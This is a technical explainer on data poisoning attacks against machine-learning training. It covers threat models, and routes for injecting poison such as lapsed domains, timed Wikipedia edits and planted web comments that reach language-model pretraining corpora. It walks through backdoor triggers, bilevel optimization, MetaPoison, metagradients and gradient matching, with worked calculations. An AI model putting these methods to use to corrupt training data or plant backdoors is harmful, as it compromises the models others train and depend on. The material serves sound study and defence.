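# Data poisoning that steers or cancels the gradients of model training

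## How training data becomes a model, and what a poisoning attacker can change

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to make a spam filter block legitimate mail as well.

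Later attacks use calculus to work out which changes to the training data would have the most effect. This is possible because most current models are trained by following gradients, which are derivatives that give the direction in which to adjust the model. The gradients are computed from the training data, so an attacker who can alter some of the data can also alter the gradients.

### From examples to parameters

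A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training searches for values of θ that fit a set of examples. Each example usually pairs an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with a label y, such as the name of the object in the photograph. The numbers that make up x are its features. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error on one example as a single number, where lower is better.

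The per-example gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to θ. It has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving θ a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on that example.

Stochastic gradient descent repeats such moves thousands or millions of times. At each step the training program draws a small random group of examples, called a minibatch, averages their per-example gradients and updates the parameters:

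θ ← θ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(x, y; θ) over the minibatch)

Here ∇ℓ is the per-example gradient, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Popular variants such as Adam rescale the step using earlier gradients, but they work from the same averaged gradients.

Training a model with one parameter is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the training data is ten points, all with x = 1 and y = 1. The model predicts θx, and the loss on each point is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)². The gradient of this loss with respect to θ is (θx − y)x, which is θ − 1 for these points. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses all ten points at every step. The average gradient at the start is −1, so the first step moves θ to 0.5. The gradient there is −0.5, so the second step moves θ to 0.75. Each further step halves the distance to 1, where the model fits every point and the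 gradient is zero.

Now an attacker adds an eleventh point, x = 1 and y = −1. Its gradient is θ + 1, which equals 1 at the start. The average gradient over the eleven points is then −9/11 instead of −1, and the first step moves θ only to 0.409. If the attacker instead adds x = 2 and y = −0.5, the gradient of that point is 4θ + 1, which also equals 1 at the start, so the first step is the same.

| Training data | θ after step 1 | θ after step 2 | θ in the end |
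| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten clean points | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The ten, plus x = 1, y = −1 | 0.409 | 0.614 | 0.818 |
| The ten, plus x = 2, y = −0.5 | 0.409 | 0.558 | 0.643 |

An example affects the model only through its gradient, so an attacker who chooses training data is also choosing gradients. This requires a loss computed separately for each example, as Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) assume in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. But a data point's gradient changes with θ, so an attacker who picks a point for its gradient at the first step must also accept the gradients it produces at later steps.

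An attacker also cannot produce every gradient. Suppose that whoever collects the ten-point dataset rejects any x or y outside the range 0 to 1. At θ = 0, the gradient of a point is −xy, which lies between −1 and 0, so no accepted point can push θ down. The most the attacker can do there is add points with zero gradient, such as x = 1 and y = 0. Once θ reaches 0.5, the same point has a gradient of 0.5 and pulls θ back down.

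Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that an attacker who can choose any features and labels can produce any gradient in squared-error regression. An attacker has much less freedom with image classifiers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that this is far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network. The gradients that single images can produce therefore fill only a thin part of the full gradient space.

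How much this hinders an attacker depends on the model. In federated learning, users compute gradients on their own devices and send them to a server, so a dishonest user can send an invented gradient. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied a version that also keeps a personal model for each user. They proved that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and some further conditions hold, a fabricated dataset can bring the shared model arbitrarily close to any target that a converging stream of invented gradients could reach.

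For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Bouaziz and colleagues found that fabricated images were less effective overall than invented gradients but could still make a network useless. However, they let their attacker make new images at every training step, which a poisoner usually cannot do.

### What the attacker may do, how much, and with what knowledge

A poisoning attacker usually finishes work before training begins. Once the poison is in the dataset, the victim chooses the network, sets the starting parameters, shuffles the data and trains in the normal way. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a typical threat model in which the attacker may alter the released data but has no influence on training. This is a handicap because the gradient of a fixed data point changes as θ changes. The attacker has to anticipate a whole course of training and cannot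 correct the poison along the way.

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Threat models for data poisoning commonly allow the attacker to add new examples, replace existing ones, perturb existing inputs or change existing labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change the labels, the inputs or both.

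Sosnin and colleagues formalize the operations as two attackers. A bounded attacker picks up to n training points and changes their features by at most ε and their labels by at most ν, each measured by a chosen distance. An unbounded attacker adds or removes up to n points with no limit on their content. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that a bounded attacker can only flip labels when ε is zero and can only alter features when ν is zero.

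Two budgets follow from this. The first is the amount of poison. Lu and colleagues measure it by the poison ratio ε_d, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of the mixed dataset is then λ = ε_d / (1 + ε_d). One poisoned point beside ten clean ones gives ε_d = 10% and λ = 1/11, about 9.1%. The share λ is also the weight of the poison in the average gradient:

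average gradient = (1 − λ) × clean average + λ × poisoned average

For the eleven points above, at θ = 0, this is 10/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 1 = −9/11, as before. Studies in which the attacker replaces examples usually report the poisoned share of the whole dataset, not the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The two measures are nearly equal at 1%, but a ratio of 100% is a share of only 50%.

The second budget limits how much each poisoned example may differ from a real one. For images, the perturbation bound ε is normally the most that any pixel value may change, so with ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Some attacks instead use a patch whose pixels can take any values but which covers only a small area of the image.

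Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the starting parameters and the order of the data, because a guarantee against such an attacker holds against every weaker one.

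An attacker without that access can train their own surrogate model on similar data, compute the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. This needs testing each time, because gradients depend on θ and the victim's θ will follow a different path from the surrogate's.

### Three goals, and poison that looks correct

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals a successful attack because accuracy falls so far.

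A targeted attack tries to make the model err on one or a few chosen inputs, for example by misidentifying a particular photograph. The attacker changes only the training data, not the photograph. Accuracy on other inputs barely changes, so testing on held-out examples does not reveal the attack.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd word in a sentence. A backdoor attack requires more access than a targeted attack, because the attacker must reach both the training data and, later, the model's inputs. But it lets the attacker control the model's response to any input containing the trigger, not just to inputs chosen beforehand.

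Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, poisoned the training data of a physical robot arm. They trained the arm to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square, using 320 recorded episodes. They added three poisoned episodes, a little under 1% of the data, in which the instruction began with the word "!Imperio" and every recorded movement was the same fixed pose. The trained arm succeeded about half the time on ordinary instructions, as it had without the poison. When the instruction included the trigger word, the arm locked into a fixed pose and never succeeded. The attack caused only part of that drop, since the trigger word also lowered the unpoisoned arm's success rate, to 27.8%. They made the poison by pairing the word with the pose, without calculating any gradients.

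Anyone who looks through the data can easily spot such crude poison. Clean-label poison is designed to pass this inspection, because each poisoned example still has a label that a human would accept. In the standard version, as described in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker replaces m examples out of a much larger number n with altered copies, changing no feature by more than ε and keeping every label.

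Circumstances can also prevent an attacker from changing labels. In malware detection, an example from NIST, anyone may submit a file to a shared collection, but antivirus software assigns the label. Poisons that alter inputs and leave labels intact can escape human review. In a test cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of them.

Gradients matter most in clean-label attacks, where the attacker cannot mislabel any examples and can only slightly change each picture. The attacker has to calculate pixel changes that are too small to see but still steer the training.

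### How poison gets into a dataset

For years most research assumed that the attacker could place data in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has since lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain can choose which images later users download from it.

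At 2023 prices, an attacker who spent $60 on web domains could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether such a small change could affect a model by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on it. They changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They also searched two of the collections and found no signs that anyone had already used the method.

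An attacker can also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Training sets draw on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time an edit for minutes before the visit. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page.

Attackers can also add text to web pages they don't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted public comment would reach a language model's training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. When they inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wanted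 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. Text in web advertisements never reached the corpus because it was missing from the scraped text.

User uploads let an attacker add data more directly. The shared robotics collection that Bühler and Schutera had in mind held about 22,900 episodes from 481 contributed datasets. Matching the 1% poisoning rate they used would take about 230 poisoned episodes, though they did not test whether the attack works at that size.

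By 2026 deliberately bad data had reached public archives. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools serve endless nonsense pages, and others serve plausible text and code with errors built in. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from these tools in the January to June 2026 crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on. One more page had passed the filters into FineWeb, a published training corpus. The amounts are tiny, and all the documents came from sites that the tools' own developers run. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

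## Calculating how a change in the data changes the trained model

An attacker who can place data in a training set could flip labels at random, which takes no calculation but usually does little damage per example. A stronger attacker calculates a derivative, which measures how much the trained model's behaviour would change if one pixel or one label in the training data changed slightly. The attacker then uses the derivative to improve the poison in small steps, much as a training program improves a model. The derivative is difficult to calculate because the data affect the finished model only through the training run, which may take thousands of steps.

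### One optimization inside another

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the attacker's task as two nested optimizations. For an indiscriminate attack:

choose P to maximize A(P) = L_val(θ*(P))

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimizes L_train(clean data and P; θ)

P is the poison, and the second line is ordinary training on the mixed data. L_val is the loss on validation data, clean examples the attacker sets aside to estimate how the model will perform on new inputs. A targeted attacker changes only the outer goal and minimizes the loss on one chosen photograph, with the attacker's wrong label treated as the correct answer.

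Trial and error is far too slow for this problem, because every candidate P needs its own training run. Nudging each of the 3,072 numbers in one CIFAR-10 image to see its effect would take as many extra runs, and the attacker would have to repeat them after every improvement. The chain rule gives a shorter way:

dA/dP = (dL_val/dθ) × (dθ*/dP)

The first factor is the gradient of the validation loss at the trained model, which any training program can compute. The second factor is how the trained parameters change when the data changes, and most research in this field has focused on calculating it.

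In the ten-point example, training settles at the average of the ten labels. Raising one label by 0.1 raises θ by 0.01, so the derivative of θ with respect to that label is 1/10. Adding the eleventh point, x = 1 and y = −1, moves θ to 0.818. Suppose the attacker's validation data is a single point with x = 1 and y = 1. The gradient of its loss is θ − 1 = −0.182, and the derivative of θ with respect to the eleventh label is 1/11. Multiplying these gives a dA/dP of about −0.017. Because this is negative, the attacker can increase the validation loss by lowering the eleventh label further. If the attacker had started from the clean solution θ = 1, the loss gradient would have been zero, and the calculation would not have shown which way to change the label.

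### Differentiating the end point

One exact way to get dθ*/dP ignores the steps of training and looks only at where they end. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero. If the attacker changes P slightly, the gradient at the old θ* is no longer zero, and θ* has to shift by just enough to make it zero again. The two effects cancel:

H × dθ* + M × dP = 0, so dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹M

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its entries are the rates at which each component of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. M contains the rates at which the gradient changes as the poison changes. This method is called implicit differentiation because the equation "gradient = 0" defines θ* without giving a formula for it.

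For the ten points, the average gradient is θ minus the average label, so H = 1 and M = −1/10, and the formula again gives 1/10. The same formula works for features. For one point's x, M at the clean solution is (2θx − y)/10 = 1/10, so the derivative of θ is −1/10. Moving a point to the right without changing its label lowers θ, because a flatter line fits it better.

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum and that H has an inverse. Both hold if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Neural network losses are not convex, and engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. Implicit differentiation can still produce a number for such a network, but the number may be wrong.

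The size of the Hessian H is another obstacle. A network with 450,000 parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian of about 200 billion entries. Storing it in 32-bit numbers would take about 800 gigabytes, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. An attacker can avoid building H by solving Hv = ∇L_val for a single vector v. This requires only products of H with vectors, which can be computed by comparing the gradient at two nearby values of θ. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the method still requires very accurate training, since an error in θ* carries over into the derivative.

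Researchers are still developing approximations that take less computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses KFAC, which approximates the curvature matrix with products of much smaller matrices, and tests it by poisoning small classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images.

### Differentiating the route

The other exact way, called unrolling, treats the training run itself as one long formula. Each step computes θₜ₊₁ from θₜ and the data by operations that have known derivatives, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. The calculation goes backward. It starts from a = dL_val/dθ at the final parameters and does two things at each step:

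1. It adds −η × a × M to a running total for dA/dP. This is the direct effect of the poison at that step.
2. It replaces a with a × (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix. This converts a derivative with respect to the parameters after the step into one with respect to the parameters before it.

H and M are the values at that step, not at the end of training. With the ten points and a learning rate of 0.5, the direct effect of one label at each step is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05. The multiplier 1 − ηH is 0.5, so each later step halves the effect of the earlier ones. After two steps, the total effect is 0.025 from the first step plus 0.05 from the second, or 0.075.

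That figure is exact for a victim who stops after two steps. If the victim trains to convergence, it misses a quarter of the true effect. With a smaller learning rate, short unrolling misses far more:

| Steps unrolled | Derivative, η = 0.5 | Derivative, η = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.0999 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| To convergence | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With one parameter, the shortfall changes only the size of the derivative, so an attacker can still tell which way to move a label. With many parameters, it can also change the derivative's direction, because a short unrolling captures most of the effect along directions in which the loss curves steeply but very little along those in which it curves gently.

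Unrolling requires neither a convex loss nor training to convergence, which makes it the natural choice for neural networks. However, it uses a lot of memory, because the backward calculation needs the parameters from every training step.

### From support vector machines to small neural networks

The first attacks of this kind used implicit differentiation on simple models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the points on or inside the margin, called support vectors, affect where the boundary lies. As long as the same points remain support vectors, the boundary moves smoothly when one of them moves, so its derivative exists. The attack copied a training point, flipped its label, moved it a small fixed distance in the most harmful direction, refitted the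 classifier and repeated. The copied point had to start well inside the margin of the class whose label it now carried, because a point too close to that class's boundary could drop out of the support vectors and stall the attack.

They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they displayed, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack visibly changed the image, straightening the foot of a 7 labeled 1 until the digit looked more like a 1. Results varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets. They also assumed that the attacker had the full training set, which they called generally unrealistic.

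*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the approach to any model with a convex, well-behaved training loss. The attacker changes many points at once to minimize the sum of how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal and how much the data has changed. In one experiment, Mei and Zhu altered records of 1,600 wines so that alcohol content appeared to be the only feature related to quality. The calculated attack needed a total change of 370 on their measure, compared with 515 for a simple rule that changed each record just enough to fit the desired model.

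The way an attacker measures effort can change the form of the attack. In one example, the attacker wants to hide a warming trend in 101 years of ice records from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The best attack spreads small edits over many years if the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, but edits only one year if the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes.

Muñoz-González and colleagues then applied unrolling to poisoning. To avoid storing the whole training run in memory, their method, back-gradient optimization, starts from the final parameters and undoes the training steps one at a time, recovering each earlier θ as it is needed. It also cuts the run short, to between 60 and 200 steps in most of their experiments.

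The algorithm undoes a step of plain gradient descent only approximately, because the step used the gradient at the earlier θ, which is unknown. The algorithm uses the gradient at the later θ instead. In the ten-point example, the second step went from 0.5 to 0.75. The gradient at 0.75 is −0.25, so reversing the step gives 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 instead of 0.5. The error is smaller when the learning rate is smaller, but it can build up over a long run.

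The attack worked well on simple models. On a spam dataset, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20% to about 50%, mostly by making the classifier misclassify 8s as 3s.

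The method had little effect on a larger network. The researchers added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones and trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. Its error barely rose, while the same number of poisoned images raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Poison made for the linear classifier had no effect on the network. The researchers suggested that deep networks may be more resilient, but the test was small, with only three digit classes and 1% poison.

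### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) unrolls only two training steps, which is less accurate than a long unrolling, and uses the computation saved to repeat the calculation over many different models.

Poison optimized for one surrogate model at one point in training may fail on the victim's model, which starts from different parameters and sees the data in a different order. The attack therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. For each surrogate, it simulated two more training steps, measured the loss on the target photograph under the wrong label, and differentiated that loss with respect to the poisoned pixels. It then averaged these gradients across the surrogates, updated the pixels, and trained every surrogate for one more epoch (one pass through the data). It repeated this cycle 60 times. When a surrogate finished training, the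 attack restarted it from new random parameters.

The poison was clean-label, with a perturbation bound of 8 and a slight colour shift. In the main experiment, it consisted of 500 altered pictures of dogs, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, intended to make newly trained networks classify one particular bird as a dog. The experiment covered ten birds, and six victim networks were trained from scratch on each set of poison. Across several network designs and two pairs of classes, between 40% and 90% of victims made the intended mistake. An earlier method, which made the poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal features, never succeeded under these conditions.

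In further tests, the poison was ineffective with a single surrogate, and removing the restarts lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%. Unrolling two steps worked better than one, but anything from two to nine steps gave about the same result. Short unrolling loses much of the true derivative, as the ten-point example shows, but that seems to have mattered little here, probably because the victim trains on the poison again in every epoch. Two steps were never enough to make the surrogates misclassify the target on average. Each pass only pushed the parameters slightly in the right direction, and the pushes added up over 200 epochs.

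The poison also worked on network designs other than the one used to make it. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's AutoML service, which hid its training method from users. The attack still worked when only part of the poison set reached the victim, and 500 images chosen at random from a set of 5,000 worked slightly better than 500 made together. But when Huang and colleagues tried to lower accuracy on all inputs, the error rose by only a few percentage points.

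The method needs a lot of computation because each look-ahead step involves the clean data as well as the poison, and so takes about as much work as an epoch of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which proposed gradient matching as a faster alternative, put the total at about 8,900 epochs, enough to train some 44 victim models. This took only about six hours on a graphics processor for a small network on CIFAR-10, but would be impractical on a dataset with millions of larger images.

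### Metagradients and the memory problem

Five years later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues returned to differentiating through the entire training run in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). They represented every adjustable part of training, including the data, as a vector z. Training with z produces a model, and f(z) is that model's score on a chosen measure, such as validation loss. The metagradient is the derivative of f with respect to z. They used it to choose training data, set learning rates and make poisoned data.

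Naive automatic differentiation stores the intermediate result of every operation in the training run, which takes terabytes even for a model trained on handwritten digits. Storing only the training state after each step (the parameters and whatever else the optimizer keeps) takes less space, but still too much for a large model trained for thousands of steps.

The REPLAY algorithm relies on the fact that training can be made deterministic. If the program fixes the data order and every other random choice, it can recreate any training state exactly by restarting from an earlier saved one. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go backward through the last segment, it restarts from that segment's saved state, divides the segment into k smaller ones, and keeps dividing the last of these in the same way until it has a few consecutive states in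 memory. It differentiates through those states, deletes them, and moves to the group before them.

For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores at most k × log_k(T) states and needs about log_k(T) extra training runs. With 4,096 steps, it stores 24 states and retrains 12 times if k = 2, or stores 48 states and retrains three times if k = 16. Storing every state would mean keeping about 4,096. Unlike back-gradient optimization, REPLAY does not reverse training steps, so the metagradient is exact up to rounding error.

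### Why ordinary training gives useless metagradients

When Engstrom and colleagues ran REPLAY on standard training programs, the exact metagradients it computed were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

Each step of the backward calculation multiplies the derivative by I − ηH. In the ten-point example that factor is 0.5, so the effect of early steps fades. A neural network's loss also curves downward in some directions, and there the factor is greater than 1. A factor of 1.1 repeated over 1,000 steps comes to about 10⁴¹, which is beyond the range of a 32-bit floating-point number. Even if a derivative that grows this way stays finite, it is accurate only for tiny changes in the data. If an attacker makes a change large enough to be useful, the trained model may be quite different from the one predicted using the derivative.

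To measure the problem, they defined metasmoothness. Choose a direction v in which to change the data and a small distance h, and let

Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h

be the measured slope of f at z. The metasmoothness is then

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h

S is the rate at which the slope changes, so despite its name, a small S means a smooth function. Computing S takes three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv, and no metagradients.

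In practice they used a version computed from the parameters instead of the loss. The score depends on whether each parameter moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, with more weight given to parameters that moved further. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean smoother training.

They then tried variations on a standard image network and kept those that scored well. Wider layers helped, and so did replacing max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on the largest value in a group, so it can switch abruptly from one pixel to another. Scaling down the network's final output was crucial, as was moving batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, to before each nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy, and following the metagradients could do more damage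 when training was smoother.

### Poisoning CIFAR-10

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, a poisoned share of 2.5%, and began with the originals unchanged. Each round of the attack had three stages:

1. Train a new model on the mixed data, from new random parameters and in a new order.
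2. Use REPLAY to compute g, the derivative of the loss on a random batch of validation images with respect to the poison.
3. Update the poison by z ← Π(z + α × sign(g)).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of g, so every number in the poison moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest permitted value. Retraining from scratch in every round keeps the poison from depending on a single training run, much like MetaPoison's restarts.

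Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean CIFAR-10 data. The attack lowered accuracy by nearly six points for each percent of the data poisoned, whereas earlier attacks had rarely lowered it by even one. The baseline was gradient canceling, which first chooses a bad model and then makes data that keep training at that model. It lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its inventors had reported larger drops, but they had not required the poisoned data to be valid images.

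The victim in this test used the smoothed training program, which a real attacker could not count on. When a corresponding ordinary program was given the same poison, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the damage done to the smoothed program. This is good evidence that the poison does not depend on the smoothing, though the two programs had much else in common and used the same clean images.

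The attacker had more freedom than in a clean-label attack. The attack could change an image by any amount that kept its pixels in the valid range. It also optimized the labels and allowed them to be mixtures, such as part cat and part truck. An ordinary CIFAR-10 file holds one class per image, so a victim would have to accept an unusual format. The 14-point drop is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with correct labels and invisible changes.

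The attacker also knew the training set and the learning algorithm, and had validation images from the same source as the test images. Such knowledge is realistic for a public dataset and a popular network, but much less so for a company's private data.

Metagradients still take a lot of computation, even with REPLAY. Besides the extra training runs, the calculation differentiates through a step that computes a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues needed 32-bit arithmetic or a close variant, and they could not use the specialized software that speeds up normal training. The rounds must also run one after another, because each starts from the poison produced by the previous one. They computed metagradients for a two-billion-parameter language model, but used them to select helpful training data rather than to attack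 the model.

Work in 2026 has mostly applied the technique to other problems, and the original experiment still appears to be the only evidence for the CIFAR-10 result. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) is the closest in purpose. Its attack on regression models differentiates through training and adjusts both the features and the labels of the poisoned points. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance, and *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients to train a text generator.

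*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many of a model's outputs back to its training data. Differentiation is linear, so one REPLAY pass can compute the metagradient of any weighted combination of outputs, and passes for a few well-chosen combinations can replace a separate pass for each output. An indiscriminate attacker already benefits from this linearity, because the average loss over thousands of validation images is a single combination and its metagradient takes one pass.

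## Steering training toward a chosen mistake by matching gradients

In gradient matching, the attacker takes one trained model, holds its parameters fixed, and alters the poison until the poison's gradient points in the direction that would produce the desired mistake. Unlike the methods in the last section, gradient matching does not estimate where training will lead.

The 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues was the first targeted poisoning attack to work on modern networks trained from random starting parameters on the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million photographs.

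### Imitating a mislabelled photograph

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter "Labrador". The simplest poison would be the photograph itself with that label. Training on it would lower the loss on the wrong answer, and a large network can memorize almost any example. A clean-label attacker cannot use the wrong label, but can try to make correctly labeled examples produce a gradient similar to that of the mislabeled photograph.

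If a group of correctly labelled Labrador pictures produces the same gradient as the mislabelled otter, training will proceed as if the otter were in the dataset. The attacker therefore wants

∇ℓ(target, wrong label; θ) ≈ average of ∇ℓ(poison, correct label; θ)

at every θ that training passes through. Matching the gradients exactly is not feasible, because their size varies enormously between the start and the end of training. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimizing

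B = 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison) = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

where g_target is the gradient of the mislabelled target and g_poison is the sum of the poisoned examples' gradients. B is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

For example, a linear classifier with two parameters gives an input x the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and assigns it to class A if the score is positive and class B if negative. With logistic loss, the gradient of an example labelled A is −(1 − p)x, where p is the probability that the model assigns to A. This gradient points opposite to x, so the angle between the gradients of two examples labelled A is the same as the angle between their inputs.

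Suppose the target is a class B point at (1, 2) that the attacker wants the model to put in class A. The attacker controls one class A example at (1, 0) and can change each feature by at most 0.5. At (1, 0), the cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Moving the example to (0.5, 0.5), the best move allowed, raises the cosine to about 0.95.

Now let θ be (2, −1.5). The target's score is then −1, so the model classifies it correctly. The table shows what happens when the model trains on the class A example alone, with a learning rate of 1.

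| Position of the class A example | Cosine with the target's gradient | Length of its gradient | Target's score after one step | Steps until the target changes class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.88 | 14 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.31 | −0.34 | 2 |

The first step on the altered example raises the target's score 5.5 times as much as one on the original. The better direction accounts for a factor of 2.1. The rest comes from a longer gradient, because the altered example lies closer to the boundary between the classes and the model gives its correct label a lower probability. The cosine objective rewards only the improvement in direction.

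### The algorithm

For an image classifier, the attack runs as follows:

1. Take a surrogate model already trained on clean data and fix its parameters.
2. Choose the images to alter from the class that the attacker wants the target to join.
3. Add a random perturbation to each image, within the bound ε.
4. Randomly shift, crop or mirror each altered image, as the victim's training program is likely to do. This is called augmentation.
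5. Compute B and its derivative with respect to every pixel of the poison, and adjust the pixels to lower B.
6. Move any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, then return to step 4. Stop after 250 rounds.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 from eight random starting perturbations and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

Step 5 differentiates a gradient, so it uses second derivatives, but it does not simulate training. It uses only the poisoned images and the target. The attacker therefore does not need the rest of the victim's training set, and can download a suitable surrogate instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues made poison for ImageNet in under four hours of GPU time, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

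On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with its standard 250 rounds, but only 40% of the time with 50. Replacing the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients lowered success from 91% to 61%, although the squared distance worked better on networks with very narrow layers.

### Whether the match lasts through training

In the linear example, a gradient's direction depends only on the input, so gradients that match at one θ match at every θ. In a deep network, the direction also depends on θ, so the match may not hold as training updates θ.

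Geiping and colleagues offer a proposition about when the attack should work. Let L be the victim's training loss on all the data and L_adv the loss on the target with the wrong label. Let γ be the angle between their gradients. Assume that L_adv cannot fall forever and that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance θ moves. The first part of the proposition is that a training step lowers L_adv whenever

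η × K < β × cos γ × ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L‖

for some fixed β below 1. (The main text of their paper prints the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it right.) The reason is that one step of gradient descent on L changes L_adv by at most

−η × ‖∇L_adv‖ × ‖∇L‖ × cos γ + η² × K × ‖∇L‖²

The first term is the attacker's gain from a step in a helpful direction, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. If cos γ is positive, the first term is larger than the second when the learning rate is small enough.

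According to the second part, if cos γ also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onward, the gradient of L_adv shrinks to zero. This does not follow from the stated conditions, because training can converge while that gradient is still nonzero. One counterexample is a model with a single parameter θ, a training loss of ½θ² and an adversarial loss of ½(θ + 1)². If training starts at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves θ and lowers both losses, and the two gradients point the same way throughout. But θ converges to 0, where the adversarial gradient is still 1.

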